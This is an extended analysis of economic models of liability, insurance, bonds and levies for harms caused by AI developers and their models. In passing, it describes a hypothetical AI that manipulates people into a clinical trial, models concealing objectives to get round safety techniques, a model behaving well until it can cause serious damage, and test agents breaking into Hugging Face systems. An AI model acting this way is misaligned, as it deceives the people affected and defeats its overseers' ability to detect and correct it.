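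This is a strong theoretical argument for joint liability when a few careless developers could each have caused an untraceable harm, but it requires the court to identify the right precaution and determine which developers took it. Golding's model allows for mistakes by the court. If the firms know no more than the court about how careful they will appear, adjusting the standard can usually still produce the right behaviour under any sharing rule. If they know more, the sharing rule matters, and letting a firm recover part of its payment from the others can work better than leaving the loss with whichever firm the victim sued. If the standard is set wrongly, the model can settle with both firms careful or both careless.

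AI developers usually know more than the court, and they write the records that the court will read. *Optimal Medical Liability for AI* (Chan 2026) models developers of medical AI who can design both the system's advice and the record on which their future liability depends. A developer could then respond to a negligence rule by improving its paperwork. Log requirements like those in the Frontier AI Product Liability Act would make this harder, but the developer would still decide much of what the record contained.

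### When harms combine

All these calculations treat the firms' risks as separate quantities that add up. *Joint Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1998) describes two firms that dump waste at one landfill, where the risks do not simply add up because each extra tonne does more damage than the last.

Suppose two firms split the damage in proportion to the tonnes each dumps, and the damage in thousands of dollars is the square of the total tonnes. If each firm dumps ten tonnes, the damage is $400,000 and each pays half. One more tonne from the first firm raises the damage by $41,000, but that firm's share, now 11/21 of the total, rises by only $31,000. The second firm pays the other $10,000. Both firms therefore dump too much under strict liability, even though they can pay and the court knows exactly how much each dumped.

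Thomas Miceli and Kathleen Segerson proposed in 1991 that each firm should pay for the damage it adds. Here each firm would pay $300,000, because the two together caused $400,000 in damage and either alone would have caused only $100,000. The payments total $600,000, more than the victim lost, so this remedy also does not balance the budget.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) proposes a method, based on the Shapley value, for dividing responsibility among AI agents that act together. The Shapley value gives each participant the average of what it adds across every order in which the participants could have joined. This may be a fair way to divide blame, and it handles causes that interact, but the shares still add up to the total. In the landfill example, the firm with 11 tonnes pays $231,000 under the Shapley value,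 the same as under proportional shares, so the incentive is just as weak.

AI agents could produce a curve like the landfill's if careless agents make others careless, as in Vaid's networks. The developer of the first agent could then be responsible for more harm than its own agent directly caused.

Some harms happen only if several firms fail to prevent them. A criminal's request might succeed only if the developer failed to train the model to refuse it and the host failed to block it. In *Shared Liability and Excessive Care*, Guttel, Procaccia and Winter use two factories on a lake to show how shared liability can fail to prevent such harms. A filter costs 6 and contamination costs 10. If one filter is enough to prevent the contamination, one factory should install it. But each expects to pay only half the damage, 5, so neither does. According to Dillbary, Landes and Posner's solution is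 to hold both parties liable at first and then shift the whole loss to the one that could have prevented it more cheaply.

The opposite problem arises if contamination happens unless both factories install filters. Two filters cost 12 and prevent a loss of 10, so society is better off without them. But once one factory has a filter, the other is the only polluter and would owe the full 10, so it buys a filter for 6. If the filters cost 4 and 8, the factory with the cheaper one will buy it whatever the other does, and the other will then buy one too. Changing the shares does not help, because a factory with a filter pays no share. The article suggests a new defence for firms whose precaution became worthwhile only because others had taken too much precaution.

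Rival AI models may be in this second position. If a criminal can use either of two models, making one safe achieves little while the other remains available. Excessive care seems less of a concern for catastrophic harm, because the loss usually exceeds the cost of precautions by so much that both firms ought to take them.

Other cases do not clearly fit these models. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes failures that spread from one compromised agent through a network of well-behaved ones, and harms in which no component breaks its specification. Under a negligence rule, no developer would count as careless. Risk-weighted shares would require each developer's own probability of causing the harm, which does not exist if the harm arises only from a combination of agents.

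Developers in one chain can also influence each other through prices. Jacob and Lovat (2016), in *Economic Analysis of Liability Apportionment Among Multiple Tortfeasors*, model an industrial operator that buys safer technology from a supplier. Neither firm can pay the full damages from an accident alone, but together they can. The operator takes too little care no matter how a court divides strict liability between them. The supplier also does too little research, unless it has a monopoly. A monopolist can charge the operator for the whole reduction in expected damages, so it earns the full value of its safety work without being liable. In the model, the operator should therefore bear as much of the liability as possible.

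A developer whose base model had no close rival might be in that position. It would depend on customers who expected to pay for accidents and could tell a safe model from a dangerous one, and AI customers often cannot tell. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues more broadly that when several parties can each reduce harm, exempting one of them from liability encourages that party to invest too little in reducing it. The ARCH Act's exemption for hosts could have this weakness.

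Legal duties placed on one firm can also change what another does. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari study minimum safety requirements for a general-purpose developer and the specialist firms that adapt its model. A co-author explains in Fast Company Middle East that rules for the specialist alone may lead it to do more on safety while the developer does less, and the product may be no safer. Their model concerns regulation, but a liability rule aimed only at deployers could plausibly have the same effect.

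### When some firms cannot pay

*Economic Analysis of Joint and Several Liability* notes that joint liability can make one wrongdoer the insurer of another. This protects victims and also changes how solvent firms behave.

Suppose C has no money and the law applies strict, joint liability by market share. A and B divide C's share, so A now bears 62.5% of every untraceable loss and B bears 37.5%. The safeguard saves A $187.5 million and B $112.5 million, more than before but still too little for either firm to buy it. If B also has no money, A bears every untraceable loss and the safeguard saves it $300 million, so A buys it, provided A still has about $67 billion to lose.

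A then has the right incentive to take care, but it also has a bad reason to leave the market. Even with its safeguard, it expects to pay $900 million a year, although its own model causes only $100 million of expected harm. The other $800 million pays for harm from B's and C's carelessness. B and C have nothing to lose, so they have no reason to take more care.

Joint liability can also make a solvent firm less careful, as Kornhauser and Revesz showed in *Apportioning Damages among Potentially Insolvent Actors* (1990). In the landfill example, suppose that a bankrupt firm has already done $60 million of damage. A second firm will add $40 million if it is careful and $70 million if it is careless. Care costs $20 million and prevents $30 million of damage, so it is worth taking.

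Under several liability, the second firm pays $60 million if it takes care, including the cost of care, and $70 million if it doesn't. Under joint liability, it owes $120 million with care and $130 million without. A rich firm takes care in both cases. But a firm with only $100 million of assets loses all of them under joint liability whether it is careful or not, so it doesn't spend the $20 million on care.

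| Second firm's assets | Joint liability | Several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Below $60 million | Careless | Careless |
| $60 million to $120 million | Careless | Careful |
| Above $120 million | Careful | Careful |

Kornhauser and Revesz call this a "domino" effect, because one firm's insolvency leads another to behave as if it were insolvent too. In their full model, neither joint nor several liability is better at every level of wealth. When each tonne does more damage than the last, a rich firm dumps less under joint liability than under several liability, because only a firm that pays for all the damage bears the full cost of its own extra waste.

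The domino effect depends on a firm's care changing the size of the damage. An AI developer's care would more often change the chance of a disaster but not its size. In that case, greater liability per disaster can strengthen the firm's reason to avoid one, or leave it unchanged if the firm would be bankrupt anyway, but cannot weaken it. The domino effect is therefore a poor argument against joint liability for rare, independent catastrophes.

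The argument that joint liability can weaken a firm's incentive to prevent harm is stronger if disasters happen together. If the same flaw in A's and C's models causes two disasters in the same month, joint liability for C's disaster may already have bankrupted A. A would then have nothing left to lose from its own disaster, which gives it less reason to fix the flaw beforehand.

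## Economic models of firms that cannot pay

If a disaster is large enough to bankrupt a firm, the firm has no financial reason to care how much worse it gets. Shavell (1986) analyzes this effect in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. An injurer with $30,000 who owes $100,000 can lose only $30,000, so the threat of liability affects him as if the harm were $30,000.

In the same notation as before, a strictly liable firm whose assets *y* are smaller than the harm *h* chooses its care *x* to minimise

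*x* + *p(x)y*

instead of the full cost to society, *x* + *p(x)h*. The firm therefore stops adding precautions too early. The poorer it is, the less care it takes, and a poor enough firm takes none.

Suppose one of the three developers in the earlier example has only $20 billion. The $200 million safeguard lowers its yearly chance of a disaster by 0.3 percentage points, so it saves the firm an average of only $60 million a year. The firm would need about $67 billion for the safeguard to be worth buying.

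A firm that cannot pay for all the harm it causes also does too much of the risky activity. If an AI developer's models cause $400 million of expected harm a year but it expects to pay only $80 million, it will keep selling models that earn it $100 million, even if nobody else gains much from them. Shavell's example is an electricity company with $100 million of assets, which might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage.

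The firm also has little reason to buy insurance. Full cover for the $100 billion disaster would cost at least $400 million a year, and $320 million of that would pay for losses the firm would never have borne. In Shavell's model, a firm that is indifferent to risk buys no cover, and a firm that dislikes risk buys none until its assets reach a critical level. If insurers cannot see how careful the firm is, that level is higher and the firm buys only partial cover. Governments could make insurance compulsory, but *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) finds that this tends to improve care only when insurers can observe how careful firms are.

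### When care costs money

Shavell assumed that taking care does not use up a firm's assets, which is true of a driver who stays alert but not of a company that buys equipment. Beard (1990), in *Bankruptcy and Care Choice*, showed that a firm that spends money on care may take too much of it. Creditors cannot take money the firm has already spent on care, so care costs a firm that might go bankrupt less than its full price. Miceli and Segerson (2002), in *A Note on Optimal Care by Wealth-Constrained Injurers*, put the cost to such a firm of an extra dollar of care at 1 − *p(x)* dollars, where *p(x)* is the chance of an accident. If that chance is 40%, the dollar costs the firm 60 cents.

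Suppose a $1 million precaution would cut the chance of a $10 million accident from 50% to 41%. It costs more than the $900,000 of expected harm it prevents, so a rich firm would not buy it. But a firm with exactly $10 million would, because the precaution lowers its expected loss from $5 million to about $4.7 million (the $1 million price plus a 41% chance of losing the remaining $9 million). Miceli and Segerson find that as a firm's assets grow, its care is at first too low, may then be too high over some range, and finally settles at the right level.

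This discount hardly matters for rare catastrophes. In the three-developer example, the discount is 0.1% of $200 million, or $200,000. It lowers the assets a developer needs from about $66.7 billion to $66.6 billion.

Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest (2004), in *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?*, show that firms that cannot pay in full can take too much care only with precautions that make an accident less likely. A firm that would go bankrupt with or without a damage-limiting precaution gains nothing by paying for it. Suppose a developer has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion of harm. An emergency shutdown system costing $100 million would cut that harm to $50 billion. The system would prevent $1.5 billion of expected harm, fifteen times its cost, but a self-interested developer with less than $60 billion wouldn't buy it.

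Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest also find that a firm that can both prevent accidents and limit their damage may spend too much on prevention and nothing on limiting damage. An AI developer in that position might train its models carefully to refuse dangerous requests but build no means of containing a model if that training failed.

### Sharing the bill with few assets

Untraceable harm and firms' inability to pay can make each other worse. If investigators trace 60% of disasters to the right developer, the safeguard saves the firm with $20 billion only $36 million a year. But dividing an untraceable loss among several firms can help, because it turns one unpayable bill into several smaller ones.

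Suppose that nobody can trace any of the disasters and that each developer owes only its own risk-weighted share. If A and B have no safeguard and C buys one, C's share of each loss falls from a third to a ninth, or from $33 billion to $11 billion. The chance of a disaster falls from 1.2% to 0.9% a year. With $25 billion of assets, C expects to lose $300 million a year without the safeguard and $100 million with it. The safeguard therefore breaks even for C when it has $25 billion of assets, instead of $67 billion.

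Once A and B are careful, C accounts for most of the remaining risk, so its share of each loss is larger and it needs $50 billion.

| How the law treats disasters, under strict liability | Assets C needs before it buys |
|---|---|
| All traced | $67 billion |
| 80% traced, nobody pays for the rest | $83 billion |
| 60% traced, nobody pays for the rest | It never buys |
| 60% traced, the rest divided by market share | $98 billion |
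| None traced, risk-weighted shares, A and B careless | $25 billion |
| None traced, risk-weighted shares, A and B careful | $50 billion |

Under the combination in the fourth row, all three developers bought the safeguard when their ability to pay was unlimited. That result holds only if C can pay almost the whole $100 billion. The combinations in the last two rows require far less money, but they depend on measuring each developer's risk.

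### Could the leading developers pay?

The best figures come from the *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that Anthropic published on 26 October 2026. American companies must file this document before they first sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from it that Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion. In the first half of the year, its operations brought in more cash than they used. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) puts the net loss for the same period at $80.7 billion, but Mowshowitz attributes this to an accounting effect of the rising share price.

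With $131 billion, Anthropic could pay for the $100 billion disaster in the example and would have good reason to buy the safeguard. On these figures, it is not judgment-proof for most harms a court is likely to see. That would not hold for a harm of $1 trillion, or for a disaster after the company had spent its cash. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

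Those commitments would also reduce what victims received. In an American bankruptcy, people with tort claims usually rank behind secured lenders and alongside ordinary suppliers. If a developer with $131 billion owed $100 billion to victims and its suppliers proved claims of $200 billion, the victims would get a third of the money, about $44 billion. The effect on deterrence would be smaller, because the owners would lose the $131 billion whoever received it.

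Insurance adds little to what a firm can pay. Anthropic warns in its S-1 filing that no single insurer may be able to cover a catastrophic AI incident, and potentially not "the insurance industry in the aggregate" either (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Insurance did not fully pay even for the company's $1.5 billion copyright settlement (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). Anthropic has also promised some uncapped indemnities, meaning it will cover certain losses of other parties, however large.

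The Associated Press reported that Anthropic's first day of trading, 19 November, valued it at roughly $1.75 trillion, 17 times the harm in the example. That figure is the number of shares multiplied by the price at which a small fraction of them changed hands, and a court could not order anyone to hand it over. Shareholders can lose what they paid but do not owe the company's debts. The company could try to sell new shares, but buyers would know that victims' claims ranked ahead of theirs. Victims could also end up owning the company through bankruptcy, but by then it would be worth much less. The share price depends on profits that investors expect for many years, and a catastrophe could drive away customers and bring a ban on the product. If the value fell by 95%, the whole company would be worth about $88 billion, less than the harm in the example.

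Share value may still matter for deterrence. Managers who hold shares would lose a lot of money in a catastrophe even if nobody sued, and Shavell's model leaves out this reason to take care. The reason is weaker if investors wouldn't blame the company, and they might not blame it for a disaster that can't be traced to one developer.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, lists several things besides lack of assets that weaken liability's deterrent effect, including the hope of a government rescue, overconfident founders and a race for market share. Trout works for a company that insures AI risks and so has an interest in the subject, but the point about racing fits Anthropic's account. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless its models help build their successors. A firm that expects to fail if it slows down has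 less to lose from a disaster, because it might have failed anyway.

Google can draw on the profits of a large search and advertising business, while a start-up that modifies a downloaded model may have almost no money. Less is known about the finances of OpenAI, which has not listed its shares. A rich company can limit its liability by putting a risky product into a subsidiary with few assets, and economists have looked for signs of this in hazardous industries.

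Even unlimited funds would not make liability work for the worst outcomes. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil points out that nobody can sue over human extinction, and that a lesser catastrophe could stop the courts from working. Nolan notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. Executives whose company caused human extinction would die too, which is some deterrent, but each would bear only one eight-billionth of the deaths.

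All of this assumes that firms care only about money. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so the law requires it to balance its shareholders' interests against those of the people it affects. Ramakrishnan thinks it would be equally unwise to treat AI companies as purely selfish or to assume that they are much more altruistic than other makers of dangerous products.

### Negligence or strict liability near insolvency

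Shavell found that negligence keeps firms careful at lower levels of wealth than strict liability does, because a firm that takes proper care is not liable. Suppose a court requires the $200 million safeguard and makes careless developers pay for all the harm they cause. A developer then buys the safeguard once it has $50 billion, because 0.4% of that is $200 million. Under strict liability, it needs $67 billion. If victims can recover only for harms that the safeguard would have stopped, the developer needs $67 billion under both rules.

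Ramakrishnan uses this result in his defence of negligence. In his example, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model in a way that carries a 1% risk of $1 trillion in damage, or in a more profitable way that carries a 1% risk of $5 trillion. Under strict liability the developer loses everything in either disaster, so it chooses the more profitable release. Under negligence it might escape liability by choosing the safer release.

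Suppose the developer has $500 billion. Under strict liability, it expects to lose $5 billion whichever release it chooses. Under negligence, choosing the safer release saves it $5 billion in expected losses if a court is certain to clear it, but only $1 billion if the chance of being cleared is one in five. The safer release prevents $40 billion of expected harm, so even a perfect court would give the developer only an eighth of the right incentive.

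The example also favors negligence unusually strongly, because the two releases differ only in the size of the damage. Dari-Mattiacci and de Geest showed that strict liability fails completely in that case. If the safer release instead cut the chance of a $5 trillion disaster from 1% to 0.2%, it would prevent the same $40 billion of expected harm, but strict liability would make it worth $4 billion to the developer, close to the most it could be worth under negligence.

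In Ramakrishnan's second, more detailed example, a developer with $5 billion could cause $200 billion of harm and can choose among three safety regimes. He argues that negligence liability gives it a significant incentive to adopt the two stronger ones. The table applies his numbers to a court that requires the advanced regime and clears any developer that has it.

| Safety regime | Chance of disaster | Firm's expected cost, strict liability | Firm's expected cost, negligence | Society's expected cost |
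|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $100 million | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic, $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced, $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $50 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive, $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $200 million | $400 million |

Strict liability leads the developer to buy the basic regime, and negligence leads it to buy the advanced one, which halves the risk. This supports Ramakrishnan. But no liability rule could make this developer buy the comprehensive regime, the best one for society, because doing nothing costs it only $100 million. If a court required the comprehensive regime, the developer would ignore the standard and buy the basic one, as it does under strict liability. To improve on strict liability, the court would have to set its standard below the best level of care, so it would need to know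 how much money the developer had.

Ramakrishnan also argues that under negligence, a company's chief lawyer can tell its leaders that following best practice on testing and safeguards offers some protection from ruin. Under strict liability the lawyer loses that argument, so business staff and programmers, who may be less sensitive to the risk, have more say. This seems plausible, although a lawyer may care more about how the company's precautions look on paper than about how well they work.

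Economists disagree about how negligence and strict liability compare when precautions cost money. Miceli and Segerson find that negligence still produces the right level of care over a wider range of wealth than strict liability does. *On the Judgment Proof Problem* finds more care under strict liability. The results may be compatible, since the extra care that Beard identified can be more than is best for society. The disagreement should matter little for AI catastrophes, because the discount on care is small when disasters are rare.

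Weil objects that if he runs someone over, a negligence court will ask whether he was speeding or drunk, not whether he needed such a large car or should have made the trip. Similarly, a developer that ran all the standard tests before releasing a model would probably not be liable if a criminal then got round its safeguards, even if its engineers had known that the safeguards were weak. Since nobody yet knows how to make the most capable models safe, following best practice may not be enough to prevent harm, and Weil wants developers to pay for the harm regardless.

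Ramakrishnan replies that a court can treat the release itself as careless. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court has held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug it should know is too harmful for anyone to take. In the lawsuits Ramakrishnan reviewed over AI models' dangerous behaviour, each developer claimed to have taken reasonable precautions. None had argued that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, a defence he thinks would invite punitive damages.

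He is probably right that the law allows such a finding. But a jury may find it easier to condemn a chatbot that encouraged a teenager's suicide than the release of a useful model that passed every standard test. The early suits offer no evidence on cases like the latter.

### Punitive damages for near misses

A firm cannot lose more than it has under either rule. Weil therefore proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. If an AI system causes harm that its developer can pay for, and the incident suggests that it could easily have gone much worse, the court would award punitive damages, on top of compensation, for the larger risk the developer took.

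In his example, a drug company has an AI system run a clinical trial. The system cannot recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it manipulates people into joining, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. Nobody at the company wanted this. Ordinary damages could compensate for the injuries, but the injuries also show that the system deceives people to reach its goal. A more cautious system with the same flaw might have waited for a bigger opportunity.

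The punitive damages for each such warning depend on how many come before each catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would do $10 trillion of harm, and a developer can pay at most $20 billion per incident. If there are 1,000 warnings for every catastrophe, the punitive damages for each should be $10 billion, which the developer can pay. With only ten warnings, they would have to be $1 trillion each, and a court could collect only 2% of that. Weil accepts this limit, and thinks that if warnings turn out to be rare, governments may need a backstop, such as requiring approval before release as they do for new drugs.

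Existing law would limit the awards long before a developer ran out of money. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for outrageous or reckless conduct, which is hard to reconcile with making careful developers pay them. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the US Supreme Court also said that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will seldom be constitutional. So an incident that did $5 million of damage could support about $45 million in punitive damages, while Weil's method might call for billions.

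The Hugging Face break-in did little damage but looks like a warning of something worse. To set the award in such a case, a court would need to estimate how much larger disasters of that kind could be and how often they would happen. Weil wants safety researchers to develop ways of making these estimates. Larger awards for small incidents would also give a developer more reason not to search its own logs.

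A related objection is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being reliable once people are rewarded for improving it. Punitive damages would reward a developer for having fewer warning incidents. The cheapest way to do that may be to train the model out of the behaviour that got the company sued, without fixing the underlying flaw. The drug company's system might stop manipulating volunteers but remain willing to deceive, leaving the catastrophe about as likely as before but without the warnings. Nolan reports Anthropic's warning that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives. That ability makes this outcome more likely.

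Weil would allow punitive damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective ways of preventing the small harm would also reduce the catastrophic risk. The developer would pay full punitive damages if the most cost-effective way to stop the manipulation also cut the chance of a catastrophe by the same proportion, and little or none if it barely changed that chance.

This would stop courts from rewarding cosmetic fixes. But where a cosmetic fix is the cheapest one, the developer would owe almost no punitive damages, so it would have no added reason to make the deeper repair. The proposal therefore works best for dangers whose small and large versions have the same cause and the same fix. Poor security around test agents may be one, since the controls that would have kept agents out of Hugging Face's systems would also help against a much worse escape. If a model behaves well until it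 has a chance to do serious damage, there would be no smaller case in which a court could charge the developer for the risk.

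## Economic models of insurance, bonds and levies

A developer with $20 billion could not pay for a $100 billion disaster, but it could pay $400 million a year, the expected cost of a 0.4% annual chance of causing one. Insurance premiums, bonds and levies all charge the firm in advance, while it still has the money. They make the firm more careful only if taking more care lowers the charge, so somebody has to measure its risk.

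### Compulsory insurance and minimum assets

In his 2005 article, Shavell analyses the usual form of compulsory insurance. Anyone who wants to carry on a dangerous activity must have assets and insurance cover that together reach a required amount *z*. Suppose the insurer can see how much care *x* the firm takes. Under competition it charges the probability of an accident times the cover, so the premium falls as care rises. The firm then minimises

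*x* + *p(x)z*

as if it owned *z* and could lose all of it.

In the three-developer example, full cover of $100 billion costs a careless developer $400 million a year and a careful one $100 million. The safeguard costs $200 million and saves $300 million in premiums, so even a developer with few assets would adopt it. Partial cover can also be enough: a developer with $20 billion in assets needs about $47 billion of cover. The safeguard then cuts its premium by $140 million and the expected loss of its own money by $60 million, which together equal the safeguard's cost. Its assets and cover must total about $67 billion, the same amount an uninsured developer would need in assets.

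A small policy gives almost no incentive to adopt the safeguard. Trout describes a poorly designed mandate with policy limits of around $100 million. At that limit, the safeguard would lower the premium by $300,000 a year.

If the insurer can't see how careful a developer is, it has to charge everyone the same, so buying the safeguard doesn't lower a developer's premium. Full cover at a flat price could make a rich developer less careful. Without insurance, a firm with the $131 billion that Anthropic reported would buy the safeguard, because it would otherwise expect to lose another $300 million a year. With full cover, the insurer would bear that loss, and the firm would have no financial reason to buy the safeguard. Shavell's rule limits this problem because a firm whose own assets meet the requirement doesn't have to buy cover.

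Paying the premium can also weaken care by leaving the firm with less to lose. In one of Shavell's examples, restated in millions of dollars, someone with $50 million could cause $100 million of harm. A precaution costing $2.49 million would cut the probability from 15% to 10%. Without insurance, the precaution reduces the person's expected loss by $2.5 million, slightly more than it costs. If the law requires about $87 million of assets and cover combined, the premium is at least $3.66 million. That leaves at most $46.34 million at stake, so the precaution saves at most $2.32 million, less than it costs. Shavell chose the numbers to make the decision close. For rare catastrophes the effect is small, because a $400 million premium takes only 2% of a $20 billion firm's assets.

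When insurers can't observe care, a pure asset requirement may work better than compulsory insurance. It doesn't weaken any firm's incentive to take care, and it keeps out the poorest firms, which would take the least. But it also excludes some firms whose work is worth the risk, so Shavell finds that the best asset requirement is always below the full harm. Firms can often raise money against future profits, so he expects compulsory full insurance to exclude fewer worthwhile firms than individuals. He would not apply either requirement where the victims are the firm's own customers, because customers who know the risk will pay less for a dangerous product. This exception might apply when an AI agent deletes the files of the business using it, but not when an agent poisons a town's water.

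These results assume that care changes the probability of an accident. Kim and Koh's *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* reworks Shavell's model for care that changes the size of the harm, and finds that it can be best to ban people from the activity altogether if they could not pay for the harm. This fits the earlier result that a firm gains nothing from a shutdown system that only limits the damage if the remaining damage would still bankrupt it.

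### What an insurer would have to see

For AI agents, the best evidence of care is probably the record of what they did. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) finds that insurers can use such records to set accurate premiums, but that accurate premiums only move losses from one party to another. The largest losses shrank only when the same records triggered a check before the agent acted. This probably doesn't contradict Shavell, because the two findings concern different decisions. A premium can give a company a reason to buy a safeguard at the start of the year, but it can't stop an agent that is about to delete a database. The evidence comes partly from simulated portfolios, because real claims histories for AI agents don't yet exist.

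Insurers can also monitor clients, refuse cover or make it conditional on particular precautions. Trout expects competing insurers to do too little of this, because once one insurer has paid to reduce a client's risk, a rival can win that client over. He favours a single specialised insurer for the few leading developers, ideally a mutual, owned by its policyholders. He would also bar the largest firms from insuring themselves through a subsidiary, known as a captive. A captive can see everything its parent does, but it has no separate owners who would lose money if it charged the parent too little.

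Under negligence law, courts often judge a firm's care by comparing it with the rest of its industry. A single insurer covering the whole industry could keep claims down by keeping the industry's standards of care low, and it would have little reason to pay for research that might raise them. Trout therefore thinks insurance works better with strict liability.

Insurance on the necessary scale may not be available. Trout expects insurers facing these risks to refuse cover, exclude the worst outcomes, or charge more than 10% of the policy limit each year. At 10%, $67 billion of cover would cost $6.7 billion a year, 25 times the expected loss on it.

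One reason for such prices is that AI losses may arrive together. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 clients who rely on the same model, and each year there is a 1% chance of a flaw that costs each of them $10 million. The average loss is $100,000 per client per year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $100 billion in the year the flaw appears. Signing up more clients who use the model only makes that bill larger. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked 55 kinds of AI threat against 26 insurance products and exclusions. They consider this dependence on a few underlying models the only genuinely new obstacle to insuring AI.

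*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) concludes that only the state can insure some risks. It proposes that private insurers and the industry cover the first layers of losses from an AI catastrophe and the government covers the rest. Its model is American nuclear power, where the two private layers come to about $13.5 billion, a fifth of what the safeguard in the example requires.

Liability insurance pays only what the client owes, so it also depends on someone being liable. If investigators trace only 60% of disasters, the safeguard saves $180 million in premiums, which is still less than the safeguard costs. If they trace none, the correct premium is zero. Compulsory insurance can therefore cover harm caused by firms that are too poor to pay, but not harm that nobody can trace.

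### Bonds

An AI developer might meet an asset requirement by holding $100 billion when it gets its licence, then spend it all on computing power before an accident. A bond addresses this problem. The developer gives money to a trustee, or finds a guarantor who promises to pay, and loses the money if a defined event occurs. Otherwise it gets the money back with interest when the bond ends.

A developer that posts a bond of *B* takes as much care as if it had *B* to lose, provided it always forfeits the bond when the event occurs. It buys the safeguard once the bond reaches the same $67 billion. Unlike insurance and levies, a bond doesn't require anyone else to observe the developer's care or estimate its risk, because the developer compares the cost of the safeguard with its own estimate of the danger.

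A $67 billion bond costs a developer about $3.3 billion a year if the money could have earned 5 percentage points more invested elsewhere. The developer pays this whether or not it buys the safeguard. For all three developers the cost is $10 billion a year, while the safeguards' net benefit to society is only $300 million a year. In this example, bonds would be worthwhile only if tying up capital cost less than about 0.15% a year. A guarantor could spare the developer the deposit, but like any insurer, it would bear the risk and need to know how careful the developer was.

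Smaller bonds make more sense for events more common than catastrophes. Suppose better controls would cut the yearly chance that a developer's test agents break into someone else's computers from 20% to 5%. A $1 billion bond would make those controls worth $150 million a year to the developer and would cost it about $50 million. As with punitive damages for near misses, such a bond helps against catastrophes only if the same controls prevent them.

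The bond's terms must also specify who decides whether the event has happened. If a court must first find the developer liable, the bond has the same weakness as insurance, because an untraceable disaster costs the developer nothing. If a regulator decides, the developer has to trust an official who may be under pressure to punish somebody. The terms could instead require every developer to forfeit its bond after any AI disaster that investigators can't trace to one developer.

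### Charging everyone for the total

Kathleen Segerson worked out a charge of this kind for farms whose fertiliser and pesticides run off into a stream. Inspectors can measure the pollution in the water, but can't tell which farm it came from. Segerson (1985), in *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, which she developed into a journal article published in 1988, proposed charging each farm according to the total. If the measured pollution is *X* and the target is *X̄*, farm *i* pays

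*t<sub>i</sub>*(*X* − *X̄*)

and also a fixed penalty *k<sub>i</sub>* whenever the total is over the target. When the total is below it, the first part turns into a subsidy. The regulator can use either part alone or both together.

Now suppose that the three developers' models cause harm through frequent scams. Investigators can measure the total harm but can't tell who caused it. Each careless developer still causes $400 million of harm a year and each careful one $100 million. The regulator sets the target at $300 million, the total if everyone is careful, and charges each developer a dollar for every dollar above it. If nobody buys the safeguard, each pays $900 million. If A alone buys it, the total falls by $300 million and so does A's bill. Buying the safeguard cuts each developer's bill by that amount whatever the others do, so all three buy it. On average, the total then meets the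 target and nobody pays anything.

The fixed penalty can have the same effect. If one developer's safeguard lowered the chance of missing the target from 60% to 35%, a penalty of $800 million would make the safeguard worth $200 million in expected penalties avoided.

A farm that cuts its pollution keeps the whole saving because the farms' total payments don't have to equal the harm. Segerson took this idea from Holmstrom's work on teams. If every unit of pollution does the same damage, the regulator doesn't need to know much about individual farms. The right rate is the damage done by one unit, and each farm finds the cheapest way to cut its pollution.

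Under the scheme, the regulator needs to know much more when damage isn't proportional to pollution or when rates differ between farms. Segerson lists the cost of cutting pollution, the damage it does and each farm's effect on the total. Segerson also notes that charging farms different rates might count as illegal discrimination.

A careful firm can also owe a large amount for harm that others cause. If A buys the safeguard and B and C don't, A pays $600 million a year although its own model causes $100 million of harm. Karp, an economist at Berkeley, discusses this worry about excessive tax burdens. The total also depends partly on luck, since a new criminal gang might raise scam losses in a year when every developer behaved perfectly.

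The charge also goes wrong if the developers cooperate. Each safeguard prevents $300 million of harm but lowers the three developers' combined payments by $900 million, so developers acting together would spend up to $900 million on it. A regulator that expected this would cut the rate to a third. But if the developers were acting separately, each would then save only $100 million by buying a safeguard, and none would buy it. Millock and Salanié, in *Nonpoint Source Pollution When Polluters Might Cooperate*, find that not knowing how far polluters cooperate severely limits what a regulator can achieve. If the regulator can pay to monitor individual firms, the best scheme they find offers cooperative groups a low group charge and taxes everyone else individually. A handful of AI developers who meet regularly to discuss safety could easily fall somewhere between acting separately and cooperating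 fully.

Group charges suit harms that happen often enough to measure. With a catastrophe, investigators would have nothing to measure until it happened, and each developer would then owe $100 billion.

### A levy on each developer

The alternative is to charge each developer every year for the harm it is expected to cause. If developer *i* has a probability *p<sub>i</sub>* of causing harm *h*, its levy is

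*L<sub>i</sub>* = *p<sub>i</sub>h*

Under the levy, a careless developer in the example pays $400 million a year and a careful one $100 million, the same as under full insurance with risk-based premiums. But nobody has to trace a disaster to its developer, sue anyone or wait for the disaster to happen. The developer needs enough money to pay the levy, not the damages. Because developers pay before any harm occurs, the levy can in principle cover even the risk of human extinction, after which nobody could sue.

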